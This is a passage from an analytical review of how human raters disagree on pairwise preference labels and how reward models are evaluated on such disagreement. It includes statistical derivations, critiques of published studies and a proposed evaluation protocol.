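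Their data also show how much a "none" option matters. In the preference format, the two students chose opposite responses in 19% of comparisons, and in another 22%, only one student had a preference. These 22% made up more than half of the disagreements, and a forced choice would have made many of them look like either agreement or opposite preferences.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of format depends on the subject. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that experts making aesthetic judgments agreed more when they compared items in pairs than when they scored them one at a time. Some of those experts never declared a tie, while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons, so a tie partly reflects the rater's habits.

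Replacing the human raters with language models changed the results more than changing the format did. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred each model's preferences by measuring how predictable the two responses were to it. Most pairs of models agreed with a kappa above 0.8, far higher than any pair of formats or students. But the comparisons that divided the models had almost no overlap with those that divided people (below 0.07), so a panel of models may not split where a panel of people would. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and newer ones may match people better.

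Instructions can also have a large effect on how much raters disagree. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), three people judged each pair of responses to prompts that contained images. In pilot rounds, some raters objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, the rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75, and unanimity about whether a response was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

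This was an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison, so practice or other changes between rounds may have contributed. The new instructions also changed what raters were judging, since a rater who concentrates on major errors has less reason to act on a preference for shorter answers or a warmer tone. That suits a benchmark meant to have clear winners, but a developer who wants to learn what users like would lose some of that information.

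### What is known about near-identical responses

Two raters who have no basis for choosing between near-identical responses should agree about 50% of the time in a forced choice, or more often if they share a habit such as picking the first response. Testing this would require measuring agreement separately for comparisons with more and less similar responses, which none of these studies did.

Zhang and colleagues' method would have removed most comparisons between near-identical responses. They excluded every comparison on which all the raters declared ties or had only slight preferences, which is how raters would usually vote on two versions of the same answer. None of their ten causes of disagreement is that the responses were too alike to rank, but this doesn't show that such comparisons are rare. Jiang and colleagues examined pairs that many raters called similar, but in quality rather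 than content.

The closest evidence is about evenly matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that the median rate of ties between two models was 11.4%, and rose to 21.1% where people preferred the two models almost equally often. But two models can be evenly matched because their responses are alike, or because each wins half the time with very different responses, and the tie rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

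A direct test would also have to establish which pairs are near-identical, and people don't agree on that either. Qiu and colleagues measured agreement on their similarity ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with more than two raters. It was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Pairs of identical responses received the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. Raters disagreed about pairs that were partly alike, so a study of near-identical responses would need several people to judge how similar each pair is, as well as several to vote on which response is better.

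## Telling different tastes from no preference

An even split can come from firm, opposite tastes, as with the dinner question, or from the lack of any preference, as with the two sentences about Canberra. It can also arise when everyone has a preference when asked but it changes with their mood, so the same person picks roast chicken on Monday and lentil curry on Tuesday. If the question is a forced choice and every vote comes from a different rater, the votes look the same in all three cases, and collecting more of them only confirms that the split is even.

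Better statistics can't tell different tastes from no preference when the votes are the same. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that if two groups of raters produce the same forced-choice votes, any test that uses only those votes will misidentify at least one of the groups at least half the time. A developer then has no basis for choosing a remedy, because giving people different answers makes sense if their tastes differ but not if they were guessing.

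### Three numbers behind a vote

The proof relies on a simple model of a rater. Score a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and no preference as 0, and imagine asking one rater about the same comparison many times. Let m be the rater's average score, and let a be the fraction of occasions on which they have no preference. In a forced choice, the model assumes that a rater with no preference flips a fair coin. Three numbers then describe the population:

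- Aggregate preference, μ, is the average of m over all raters. It determines the preference share, since p = (1 + μ)/2.
- Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same average and 1 if half the raters always choose A and half always choose B.
- The no-preference share, α, is the average of a over all raters.

| Population | Forced-choice vote | Same rater gives two different answers | Raters choosing "tie" if they can | τ | α |
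|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50:50 | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone's preference changes from day to day | 50:50 | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50:50 | 50% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

An even vote shows that μ is 0, but α could still be anything from 0 to 1, and τ anything from 0 to 1 − α. In general, τ + α can't exceed 1 − μ², so the limit falls as the vote becomes more lopsided, from 0.84 for a 70:30 vote to 0.19 for a 95:5 vote.

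### Asking the same rater twice

As before, two different raters disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. In a forced choice, a rater with average m chooses A with probability (1 + m)/2, so two answers from that rater differ with probability

2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2.

Averaged over all raters, this is (1 − mean of m²)/2. The variance of m is the mean of m² minus μ², so

disagreement between raters − disagreement of a rater with themselves = τ/2.

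Moods and guesses make people disagree with themselves as well as with each other. Subtracting people's disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other removes the effect of moods and guesses, and leaves the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people.

Suppose 20% of raters always choose A, 20% always choose B, and 60% have no preference and flip a coin. Two different raters disagree 50% of the time. The 40% with firm preferences never contradict themselves and the other 60% do so half the time, so two answers from the same rater differ 30% of the time on average. The gap is 20 percentage points, so τ is 0.4.

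A tie option shows why the other 60% keep changing their answers, which repeated questions don't. If they are guessing, they will choose "tie" and α will be 0.6. If they have real preferences that change from day to day, few of them will choose it and α will be close to 0.

A tie option isn't enough by itself either. If every rater had no preference 60% of the time and was otherwise equally likely to favor A or B, the answers would again be 20% A, 20% B and 60% "tie", but τ would be 0 because no rater would lean toward either response over time. Telling this population from the previous one also requires asking each rater the same question more than once.

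### The cost of repeated questions

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* also proposes a rule for acting on the two estimates. The developer should ask for more information or avoid picking a winner if α is above a threshold, personalize if α is low but τ is above a threshold, and treat the split as noise if both are low. Because α takes priority, the rule would call for more information in the example above, even though 40% of the raters have firm and opposite tastes, so it seems better to report both estimates than only the decision.

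The paper gives a formula for how much data is enough to guarantee the right decision with 95% probability. For a single comparison whose τ and α are each at least 0.15 from their thresholds, the formula gives about 6,800 repeat pairs (two answers from one rater), 27,200 single votes and 430 answers to a question with a tie option. These amounts are large, but they come from a worst-case bound, so less data may be enough.

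The paper's simulations used far less data. Each of the 360 artificial comparisons had 512 single votes, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and an equal number of answers with a tie option. Only repeats and ties together recovered all three decisions reliably, and even then individual estimates were rough. With 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of τ is about 0.12, so the estimate for a comparison with a true τ of 0.02 would exceed the paper's threshold of 0.15 roughly one time in six. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the paper has no data from human raters.

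Developers usually need to know whether a whole category of comparisons divides people in a lasting way, rather than τ for a single comparison. The formula still works when both kinds of disagreement are averaged over many comparisons. For example, a developer could take 1,000 comparisons from one category and, for each one, ask one rater twice and a second rater once. Those 3,000 answers would give the category's average τ to within about 0.09.

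The developer has to measure disagreement between raters on the same comparison before pooling the votes. If all raters prefer A in half the comparisons and B in the other half, the pooled vote is even and no rater ever changes an answer. The pooled figures would then give a τ of 1, although the raters all agree.

The two questions about the prompt and the responses provide natural categories for comparisons. If the definitions are right, comparisons between different answers to an open-ended prompt should often have a high τ and a low α, while comparisons between near-identical responses should have a τ close to 0 and a high α. This is still a prediction, but testing it would be fairly cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. If each comparison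 has only one rater, adding a second rater to the repeated ones would cost another $250. Dividing the repeated comparisons among four categories would give each category's average τ to within about 0.25, which is enough to tell 0.1 from 0.8 but not from 0.3.

### When the assumptions fail

The method assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on the first. If raters remember what they chose and want to look consistent, they will seem to have firmer preferences than they do. Suppose nobody has a preference between the two Canberra sentences, but half the raters remember their first answer and repeat it. Two different raters will disagree 50% of the time, but raters will contradict their own first answer only 25% of the time on average, which gives a τ of 0.5 when the true value is 0.

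Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 other items between the two showings, and separate sessions where possible. If the delay lasts several months, people's tastes can change, and the method would count that change as inconsistency and underestimate τ. A delay of days or weeks is probably a reasonable compromise, though the right length will depend on how memorable the responses are, since a rater is more likely to remember a joke than a paragraph about tax law.

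Position habits cause a different error. Suppose 60% of raters have no preference and pick the first response 70% of the time, while the other 40% split evenly. A developer who always showed the same response first would see it get 62% of the votes and conclude that people slightly prefer it. Habits can also look like tastes. If half the raters always pick the left response and half always pick the right, and the positions never change, τ will be 1 even for identical responses.

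Randomizing the positions separately at each showing solves this, because a rater who always picks the left response then in effect chooses between A and B at random. Always swapping the positions on the second showing doesn't work, because that rater would switch responses every time and τ would be negative. Swapping is still useful as a separate test for position habits.

Using the tie option also means assuming that the raters who choose "tie" are the same ones who guess when that option isn't offered. But a rater who slightly prefers the curry may choose "tie" to save effort and still pick the curry every time in a forced choice. That rater would count toward both α and τ. Under the model, τ, α and μ² can't add up to more than 1, so a larger total (beyond sampling error) means that something is wrong with the model or the questions. A smaller total doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

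Even an accurate τ may not measure taste. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both could be perfectly consistent and still disagree, because they are answering different questions. Clearer instructions might remove such a disagreement, but they wouldn't change a difference in taste, such as a vegetarian's preference for a meatless dish. To find out which kind of disagreement they have, developers need to interview raters or repeat the comparison with more specific criteria.

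### Choosing the question

A rater who chooses "tie" could mean that both responses are good, that they say the same thing, or that the rater can't tell which is right. A single tie option counts all three together. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that giving raters a separate option for each meaning recovers each one's share of the ties, though it still doesn't measure τ.

| Question | What the answers add | What remains unclear |
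|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between A and B | The preference share | Whether raters have a preference |
| A, B or "tie" | The no-preference share | Why the rater didn't choose |
| A, B, "both good", "same content" or "cannot tell" | The reason for not choosing | Whether raters use the options alike |
| "Slightly" or "much" better | The stated strength of the preference | Whether a strong preference lasts |
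| Which responses are acceptable, then which is better | Whether the losing response would also do | Whether the choice would last |

Separate tie options let raters show which of the two sources of split votes applies. Someone who would happily eat either dinner can choose "both good", and someone reading the two Canberra sentences can choose "same content". "Cannot tell" is useful when one answer is right but the rater doesn't know enough to identify it, as with the two claims about a drug's safety in pregnancy. The developer then needs a better-informed rater rather than more raters.

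Some raters declare ties much more readily than others. Offering a tie option on repeated items would show whether the same raters keep choosing "tie". If they do, much of the no-preference share may come from those raters' habits rather than from the responses.

Asking separately whether a response is acceptable is most useful when people want different answers, because it can reveal one they would all accept. It may also work better than asking about preference in exchanges that hardly anyone cares about. For greetings and routine acknowledgments, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers ask only whether the response is acceptable.

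Xu and colleagues favor collecting several types of feedback. They cite work by Metz and colleagues in which combining ratings, comparisons and written evaluations could train better reward models than any one type. But every extra question takes time, and tired raters give worse answers. A sensible compromise is to include one tie option throughout and use the longer questions and repeats only on a small random sample of each category.

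### How often raters repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides the most direct evidence on whether raters agree with themselves. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal information and one without. They could rate either answer "slightly" or "much" better, or say the two were about the same. Ten participants judged some pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

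| First answer | Chose the same side again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Strong preferences plausibly last longer, but a difference of 15 percentage points in such a small sample could easily be chance. The 75 judgments also came from only ten people, so one or two erratic participants could have affected the results a lot. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model on only the "much better" judgments, 291 of 821.

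About a third of the time, participants didn't make the same choice three days later, even though they were judging noticeably different answers to their own questions. A language model had ranked 100 candidate pairs for each participant, and the researchers kept the 15 with the largest differences that came from the personal information. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than to the other response, which would make the preferences look less stable than in a forced choice.

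The study can't provide an estimate of τ, because each participant judged responses to their own questions and no two people saw the same pair. If the answers had been forced choices, self-disagreement of 32% would mean that τ was at most 0.36. A rate from another dataset, such as MultiPref, can't fill in for the missing rate of disagreement between raters, because the gap between the two rates could then just as well reflect differences between the datasets. Both rates have to come from the same comparisons.

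### The argument that many labels express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave later answers that were barely related to their earlier ones, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Later researchers found that adding an "I don't know" option could change survey results greatly.

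Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from a rater who has no preference. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as a misread response. A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes. They recommend discarding or downweighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, fixing the causes of artifacts, and reserving methods that represent different views for genuine preferences.

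To see how often each type occurs among unstable ratings, they searched PRISM for cases where one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

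These cases show that some raters have no settled view, but they don't show how common this is. All 44 were chosen because they were inconsistent, so the result doesn't mean that 57% of PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so it is not surprising that all 18 such cases were classified as non-attitudes.

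Estimates of how often raters are inconsistent depend heavily on which ratings the researchers compare. The main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent, while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which people should score differently.

In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts rated for harmfulness, Ghafouri and colleagues looked at three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0.

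All of this evidence concerns scores, and a rater's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. A rater who gives A and B scores of 80 and 60 one day and 50 and 30 the next has lowered both scores by 30 points but still prefers A by 20. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better.

### Did filtering remove noise or lenient raters?

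The paper's most prominent result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract and main text both give this figure, but the appendix doesn't derive it. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and compared their majority verdict with that of all raters. Using only the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

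Seventeen reversals would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts. The two counts together would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, but adding them would combine the effects of two opposite filters. If the dataset has 150 prompts, keeping only the more consistent raters changed about 11% of the verdicts. Because the calculation behind the percentage isn't available, it is safer to cite the two counts.

The way the researchers identified inconsistent raters has a more serious problem. They measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. They didn't use repeated items. A careful rater should give different scores to a mild prompt and a severe one, but this measure counts that as inconsistency. Someone who scored every prompt on a theme 95 would look very consistent.

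The same problem may explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that less consistent raters are more permissive. But a person who rates nearly everything on a theme as extremely harmful has little room to vary, so strict raters may look consistent partly for that reason. The average rater's scores also varied less within a theme than they would have in random sets, which is some evidence that most ratings are not arbitrary.

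Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering out the less consistent raters improves a reward model. It should help if those raters were guessing. But if they had a more lenient view of harm, filtering would remove one side of a real disagreement and make the remaining ratings look like a consensus.

### Disagreement as information

That possibility worries Xu and colleagues. They argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement because it reflects the variety of human values, even when doing so doesn't make a model more accurate. They want developers to recruit raters who represent the intended users and to release each rater's labels. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest keeping the minority's reasons alongside it, as courts do when they publish dissenting opinions.

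Xu and colleagues agree that some labels are mistakes and that these are hard to tell from legitimate disagreement in practice. They cite the low share of errors in Zhang and colleagues' samples as evidence that most disagreement is legitimate. But a low error rate isn't enough to show this. A rater who carefully reads two near-identical responses and then picks one at random hasn't made an error, but the choice doesn't reflect their values.

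Ghafouri and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, want to represent different views when the preferences are genuine. The two groups mainly disagree about what to do with a split that nobody has investigated. Xu and colleagues would preserve it, while Ghafouri and colleagues would test the ratings first. Keeping each rater's labels seems the better default because a developer can filter them later but can't recover a view that the dataset no longer contains. However, keeping them doesn't justify training a model to reproduce every split.

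Different tastes are a more likely explanation for split votes if raters contradict themselves much less often than they contradict each other, and if their choices predict what they choose on other prompts. For example, a vegetarian who votes for a lentil curry recipe should also reject one for beef stew. Raters' preferences should also stay the same when the wording of the question or the order of the responses changes. A lack of preference is more likely if raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, and if many choose "tie" or "cannot tell" when those options are available.

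Researchers could apply the same test to the harm ratings by asking the more permissive raters to score the prompts again after a few weeks. If their scores stayed low, those raters would have a consistent standard that differs from the majority's, and filtering them out would be hard to justify. Ghafouri and colleagues would have much better grounds for excluding them if their scores varied at random.

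## Testing a reward model on each kind of comparison

A reward model can do well on comparisons where people agree and badly where they split, and a single score for the whole test set won't show this. To check for this, Padmakumar and colleagues scored a reward model separately on each category of comparison. Their experiment is early and uses a small, older model. They presented it at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024.

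The model came from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It uses DeBERTa-V3, a 2021 text encoder far smaller than the language models developers now turn into reward models. Padmakumar and colleagues chose it because its training data were public and it was then the most downloaded reward model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Padmakumar and colleagues drew 25 comparisons at random from each of six datasets. Four of the datasets had supplied the model's training data: WebGPT (answers to questions, written with the help of web searches), Anthropic's HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant), OpenAI's collection of summaries, and a set of synthetic pairs they call InstructGPT-J. The other two, PRISM and UltraFeedback, were not used in training. The researchers don't say whether they held the 100 comparisons from the first four datasets out of training, so the model may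 have been trained on some of them.

Three raters sorted every comparison by the two questions about the prompt and the responses. They then estimated how many people out of ten would prefer response A and how many would prefer B. Padmakumar and colleagues averaged the three estimates and compared the result with the preference share the reward model predicted.

### Results by category

| Comparisons | Number | Correlation | 95% interval (calculated) | Mean absolute error |
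|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several valid answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.43 to 0.69 | 0.263 |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.802 | 0.66 to 0.89 | 0.163 |
| Near-identical responses | 26 | 0.631 | 0.32 to 0.82 | 0.176 |
| Distinguishable responses | 124 | 0.640 | 0.52 to 0.73 | 0.244 |

Padmakumar and colleagues don't report intervals. Those in the table come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into

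z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With n comparisons, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the 106 comparisons with several valid answers, z is 0.650 with a standard error of 0.099. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, which converts back to a correlation between 0.43 and 0.69.

By both measures, the reward model did worse on prompts with several valid answers. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the two values of z differ by about 2.5 standard errors. If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

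Near-identical responses show no such drop. Their correlation is almost the same as for distinguishable responses, and their error is lower. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion, describing the model as slightly more robust on these comparisons. The results therefore support the abstract's claim about prompts with several valid answers, but not its claim about near-identical responses. They don't rule out the second claim, because with 26 comparisons the true correlation could be as low as 0.32.

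They also did not report results separately for the four combinations of prompt type and response-pair type. If whether a prompt has several valid answers is unrelated to whether raters can tell the responses apart, only about eight of the 150 comparisons would have both a single correct answer and near-identical responses, too few to draw any conclusions about that combination.

### Errors in the published tables

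Some of the subgroup counts don't add up. For the familiar datasets, Padmakumar and colleagues list 66 comparisons with several valid answers and 40 with one correct answer, which makes 106 instead of 100. For the unfamiliar datasets, they list 34 and 10, which makes 44 instead of 50. Swapping the 40 and the 34 corrects every total and reproduces the published average errors of 0.218 for familiar datasets and 0.265 for unfamiliar ones. The printed counts give 0.214 and 0.263, so the mistake is probably only in the counts.

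The results for two of the datasets may also be swapped. Padmakumar and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.573 on the synthetic pairs and 0.974 on Anthropic's data. But OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, the page that accompanies the model, reports an accuracy of 99.88% on the synthetic pairs and 69.25% on Anthropic's data. OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern makes the better synthetic response trivial to spot. The correlations would make more sense if the two rows were exchanged, though this is a conjecture, and accuracy on stored labels isn't the same as correlation with estimated shares. Swapped labels wouldn't affect the results by category.

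### Three guesses in place of a population

The raters' estimates are the weakest part of the design. Asking people to guess how others would vote is attractive when there are only three raters, because three votes can produce only four different shares, while the average of three estimates out of ten can take 31 values. A rater who prefers the rhymed goldfish poem can also report that most people would choose the funny one.

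However, people's guesses about others' answers are biased toward their own. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Willing students predicted that 61% of other students would do it, and unwilling students predicted 30%. If all three raters share a taste, they will probably overestimate how common it is, and averaging their guesses won't remove the bias.

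Padmakumar and colleagues say that evidence favors asking raters for estimates over counting their own votes, but they give no figures. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on a different task in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*. They collected 50 votes on the emotion in each of 40 ambiguous face photographs, then checked how well small groups could reproduce the distribution of votes. In one condition, people divided 100 tokens among five labels to show how they thought others would vote, which is close to what Padmakumar and colleagues asked.

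With two or three people, this worked better than counting single votes. But people who divided the tokens by their own view did about as well as those who guessed others' views, so the gain seems to have come from the more detailed answer. Most differences between methods disappeared with ten or more people. Chung and colleagues also found that people put too many tokens on too few labels, so a rater with the same habit would answer "9 to 1" where the population splits 7 to 3.

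The estimates were a reasonable way to use three raters, but they can't replace a real vote. Like votes in a forced choice, they also don't show whether a split comes from different tastes or from no preference, because the question had no option for a tie. In the published instructions, the last of the eleven options is a misprint that repeats the first, "10 A 0 B". If the raters saw that version, they had no clear way to record a unanimous preference for B.

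The same raters also sorted the comparisons just before making their estimates. A rater who has just labeled two responses "essentially the same content" will feel some pressure to answer "5 to 5", even if real people would favor one of them. This could make the near-identical category look more evenly split than it is.

### How correlation and error can mislead

The correlation between predicted and true shares depends on how much the true shares vary as well as on how accurate the predictions are. Suppose a reward model's predictions miss the true shares by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true shares have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation will be 0.83. If their standard deviation is 0.15, the correlation will be 0.60, although the predictions are equally accurate. This drop is about as large as the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and the true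 shares probably vary less when a prompt has several valid answers.

Noise in the raters' estimates also lowers the correlation. *Poolwise* (2026), which evaluates reward models on HelpSteer2, reports a reliability of 0.71 to 0.73 for the average of three raters' helpfulness scores, where 1 would mean no noise. With a reliability of 0.72, a perfect model would reach a correlation of only √0.72, or about 0.85. If raters found it harder to guess how people would vote on open-ended prompts, the correlation on those prompts would be lower. But noise would explain the whole gap only if reliability on those prompts were about half what it was on the others. Padmakumar and colleagues don't report how well the three estimates agreed.

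Mean absolute error doesn't depend on the spread of the shares in the same way, and it was also clearly higher for prompts with several valid answers, so the drop in correlation is unlikely to be only an artifact of bunched shares. On these prompts, the model missed by an average of 0.263, or 2.6 people out of ten. A model that always predicted an even split would have done better if the raters' average estimate was typically within 2.6 of five. Without knowing how far those estimates typically were from five, we can't tell whether the reward model did better by this measure than always predicting an even split.

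A low error is easy to achieve on near-identical responses, because the predicted and true shares both tend to be near 0.5. So an error of 0.176 is rather large for these comparisons.

The correlation of 0.631 is odd for the same reason. If raters had no reason to prefer either response in a pair, nearly all their estimates would have been close to five out of ten, with little variation for a model to predict. Raters probably saw a difference in some of the 26 pairs, perhaps in length or tone, and a few pairs with lopsided estimates can produce a high correlation in a sample this small.

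### Differences between datasets

The categories also contain different mixtures of datasets. Correlations ranged from 0.248 on UltraFeedback to 0.974 on Anthropic's data, so a category could look hard only because it contains many comparisons from a hard dataset. With the corrected counts, 80% of the comparisons from unfamiliar datasets had several valid answers, compared with 66% of those from familiar ones.

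Comparing the two kinds of prompt within each group removes this imbalance. In the familiar datasets, the correlation was 0.691 for prompts with several valid answers and 0.835 for prompts with one correct answer. In the unfamiliar datasets, it was 0.251 and 0.694. The average of the two differences, weighted by precision, is about 2.1 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.5 before. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker, and imbalances among the individual datasets could still explain part of it. For example, if many of the single-answer prompts came from the synthetic pairs, the surface pattern that OpenAssistant suspected would have made that category easy.

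### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated this breakdown with human votes and a current reward model. The closest is *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), which tested seven reward models on everyday subjective requests. Their accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, whose tasks mostly test correctness, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the subjective requests.

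This agrees with the finding about prompts with several valid answers, but accuracy is a poor measure of it. If people split 70:30 on every comparison, a model that predicts the split perfectly still matches only 70% of individual votes. *RMGAP* (2026) avoids the problem by stating in each prompt which style the user wants. The best reward model it lists averaged about 70%, but following a stated preference is a different skill from predicting how a population divides. Neither study separates near-identical responses from the rest.

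### A protocol for repeating the test

A developer could start with MultiPref. Its responses come from language models and every comparison has more than one rater, which are the two conditions that *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* set for comparing predictions with vote shares. The only new labels the developer would need are answers to the two sorting questions. Because MultiPref is public, the developer must also check that the reward model wasn't trained on it.

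A new test set would give cleaner results. The developer should take an equal number of comparisons from each of the four categories in each dataset, and include datasets that the model wasn't trained on. One group of people should sort the comparisons into categories and another should vote on them. Each voter should see comparisons from every category, with the order of the comparisons and the positions of the responses randomized, so that the habits of one group of voters aren't mistaken for a property of one category.

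About 80 comparisons in each of two categories give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 0.57 versus 0.80. Detecting 0.60 versus 0.70 takes about 520 per category. *SHOE* (2026), a study of a metric for image descriptions, illustrates the precision possible with a sample of about that size. Its correlation of 0.799, measured on 500 items, had an interval of 0.765 to 0.829. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) had three raters and only 50 items per condition, and could not distinguish an 8-point shift in agreement from noise. Around 500 comparisons per category is a sensible target.

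Ten votes per comparison would bring the total to 20,000 votes, which would cost $10,000 at the 50 cents per label implied by Ghafouri and colleagues' example budget. For a fixed number of votes, adding comparisons is usually better than adding voters when estimating a correlation for a whole category. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that the best balance depends on the metric, and that as many as 100 raters per item could make some tests more sensitive.

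The 20,000 votes should also come from hundreds of people, because a strict rater is strict about everything, and having that rater judge more items doesn't average the strictness away. In simulations based on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the researchers modeled how each rater behaves across items.

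**Ties.** Voters should be able to choose "tie", which counts as half a vote for each response, and the developer should report the tie rate for each category separately. The tie option also reduces noise. If ten people all choose "tie", each response's share is exactly 0.5, but if they each had to pick a response at random, the vote would be 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time. The developer should also repeat a small random sample of comparisons.

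**Metrics.** No single number is enough, because each can mislead in a different category.

| Measure | What it is for | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Whether the model knows which comparisons are lopsided | Correct for noise in the votes; don't rely on it for near-identical responses |
| Mean squared error | How far predictions are from the true shares | Subtract sampling noise; compare with always predicting 50% |
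| Calibration error | Whether predicted percentages can be taken literally | Report alongside squared error |
| Average distance of predictions from 50% | Whether the model invents a preference between near-identical responses | Check the tie rate first |

Sampling noise can be substantial. If the true share is 0.5 and ten people make a forced choice, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.025. The developer can remove this noise by subtracting the variance of the votes on each comparison, divided by the number of votes, from the squared error. Correlation is harder to correct when responses are near-identical. If their true shares vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05, a perfect model's correlation with ten forced choices per comparison is about 0.30.

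The correlation also depends on which response is called A, because always calling the winner A halves the range of the shares. The developer can solve this by entering each comparison twice, once in each order, as long as the two entries count as one comparison when calculating the interval.

We can test whether a bad result comes only from overconfidence by dividing every reward gap by a constant fitted on separate data. If the reward model is still much worse on prompts with several valid answers, it can't distinguish the comparisons that divide people from those that don't. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same correction to a language model that judges responses, dividing the numbers behind its predictions by a constant. The judge's mean squared error fell from 0.116 to 0.084, although its choice of winner never changed. The votes came from Google's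 Gemini 2.5 Flash playing various personas, so the experiment demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about human preferences.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of the judge to predict vote shares. It had a lower squared error than the rescaled judge (0.076) but a slightly higher calibration error (0.088 against 0.083), so which judge looks better depends on which measure a developer publishes.

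**Intervals.** Fisher's intervals account for the choice of comparisons but treat the raters as fixed, so the intervals for the 2024 experiment don't show how much the results would have changed with three other raters. A developer with a larger panel can account for both by resampling the comparisons and the raters several thousand times and recalculating every measure each time. The most useful interval is for the difference between two categories, because the test is meant to estimate that difference.

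## Reward models on prompts with several valid answers

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model has to score each one. One reasonable aim is to give all seven similar scores and every wrong answer a much lower one. Another is to predict which answer most people would choose, and most training and testing of reward models favors this second aim.

These aims can conflict. Suppose 70% of people would choose "blue" over "orange". Both answers are valid, so under the first aim the gap should be near zero, but a reward model that predicts vote shares should have a gap of 0.85. Many benchmarks only count how often a reward model gives the higher score to the response a person chose. On such a benchmark, a reward model that scored both colors equally would get 50% with ties broken at random, while one that scored "blue" higher by any amount would get 70%.

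*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) includes a test of this kind. An ensemble of language models acting as judges matched about 69% of human choices, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, matched between 56% and 57%. The 150 comparisons that Padmakumar and colleagues collected tested predictions of vote shares.

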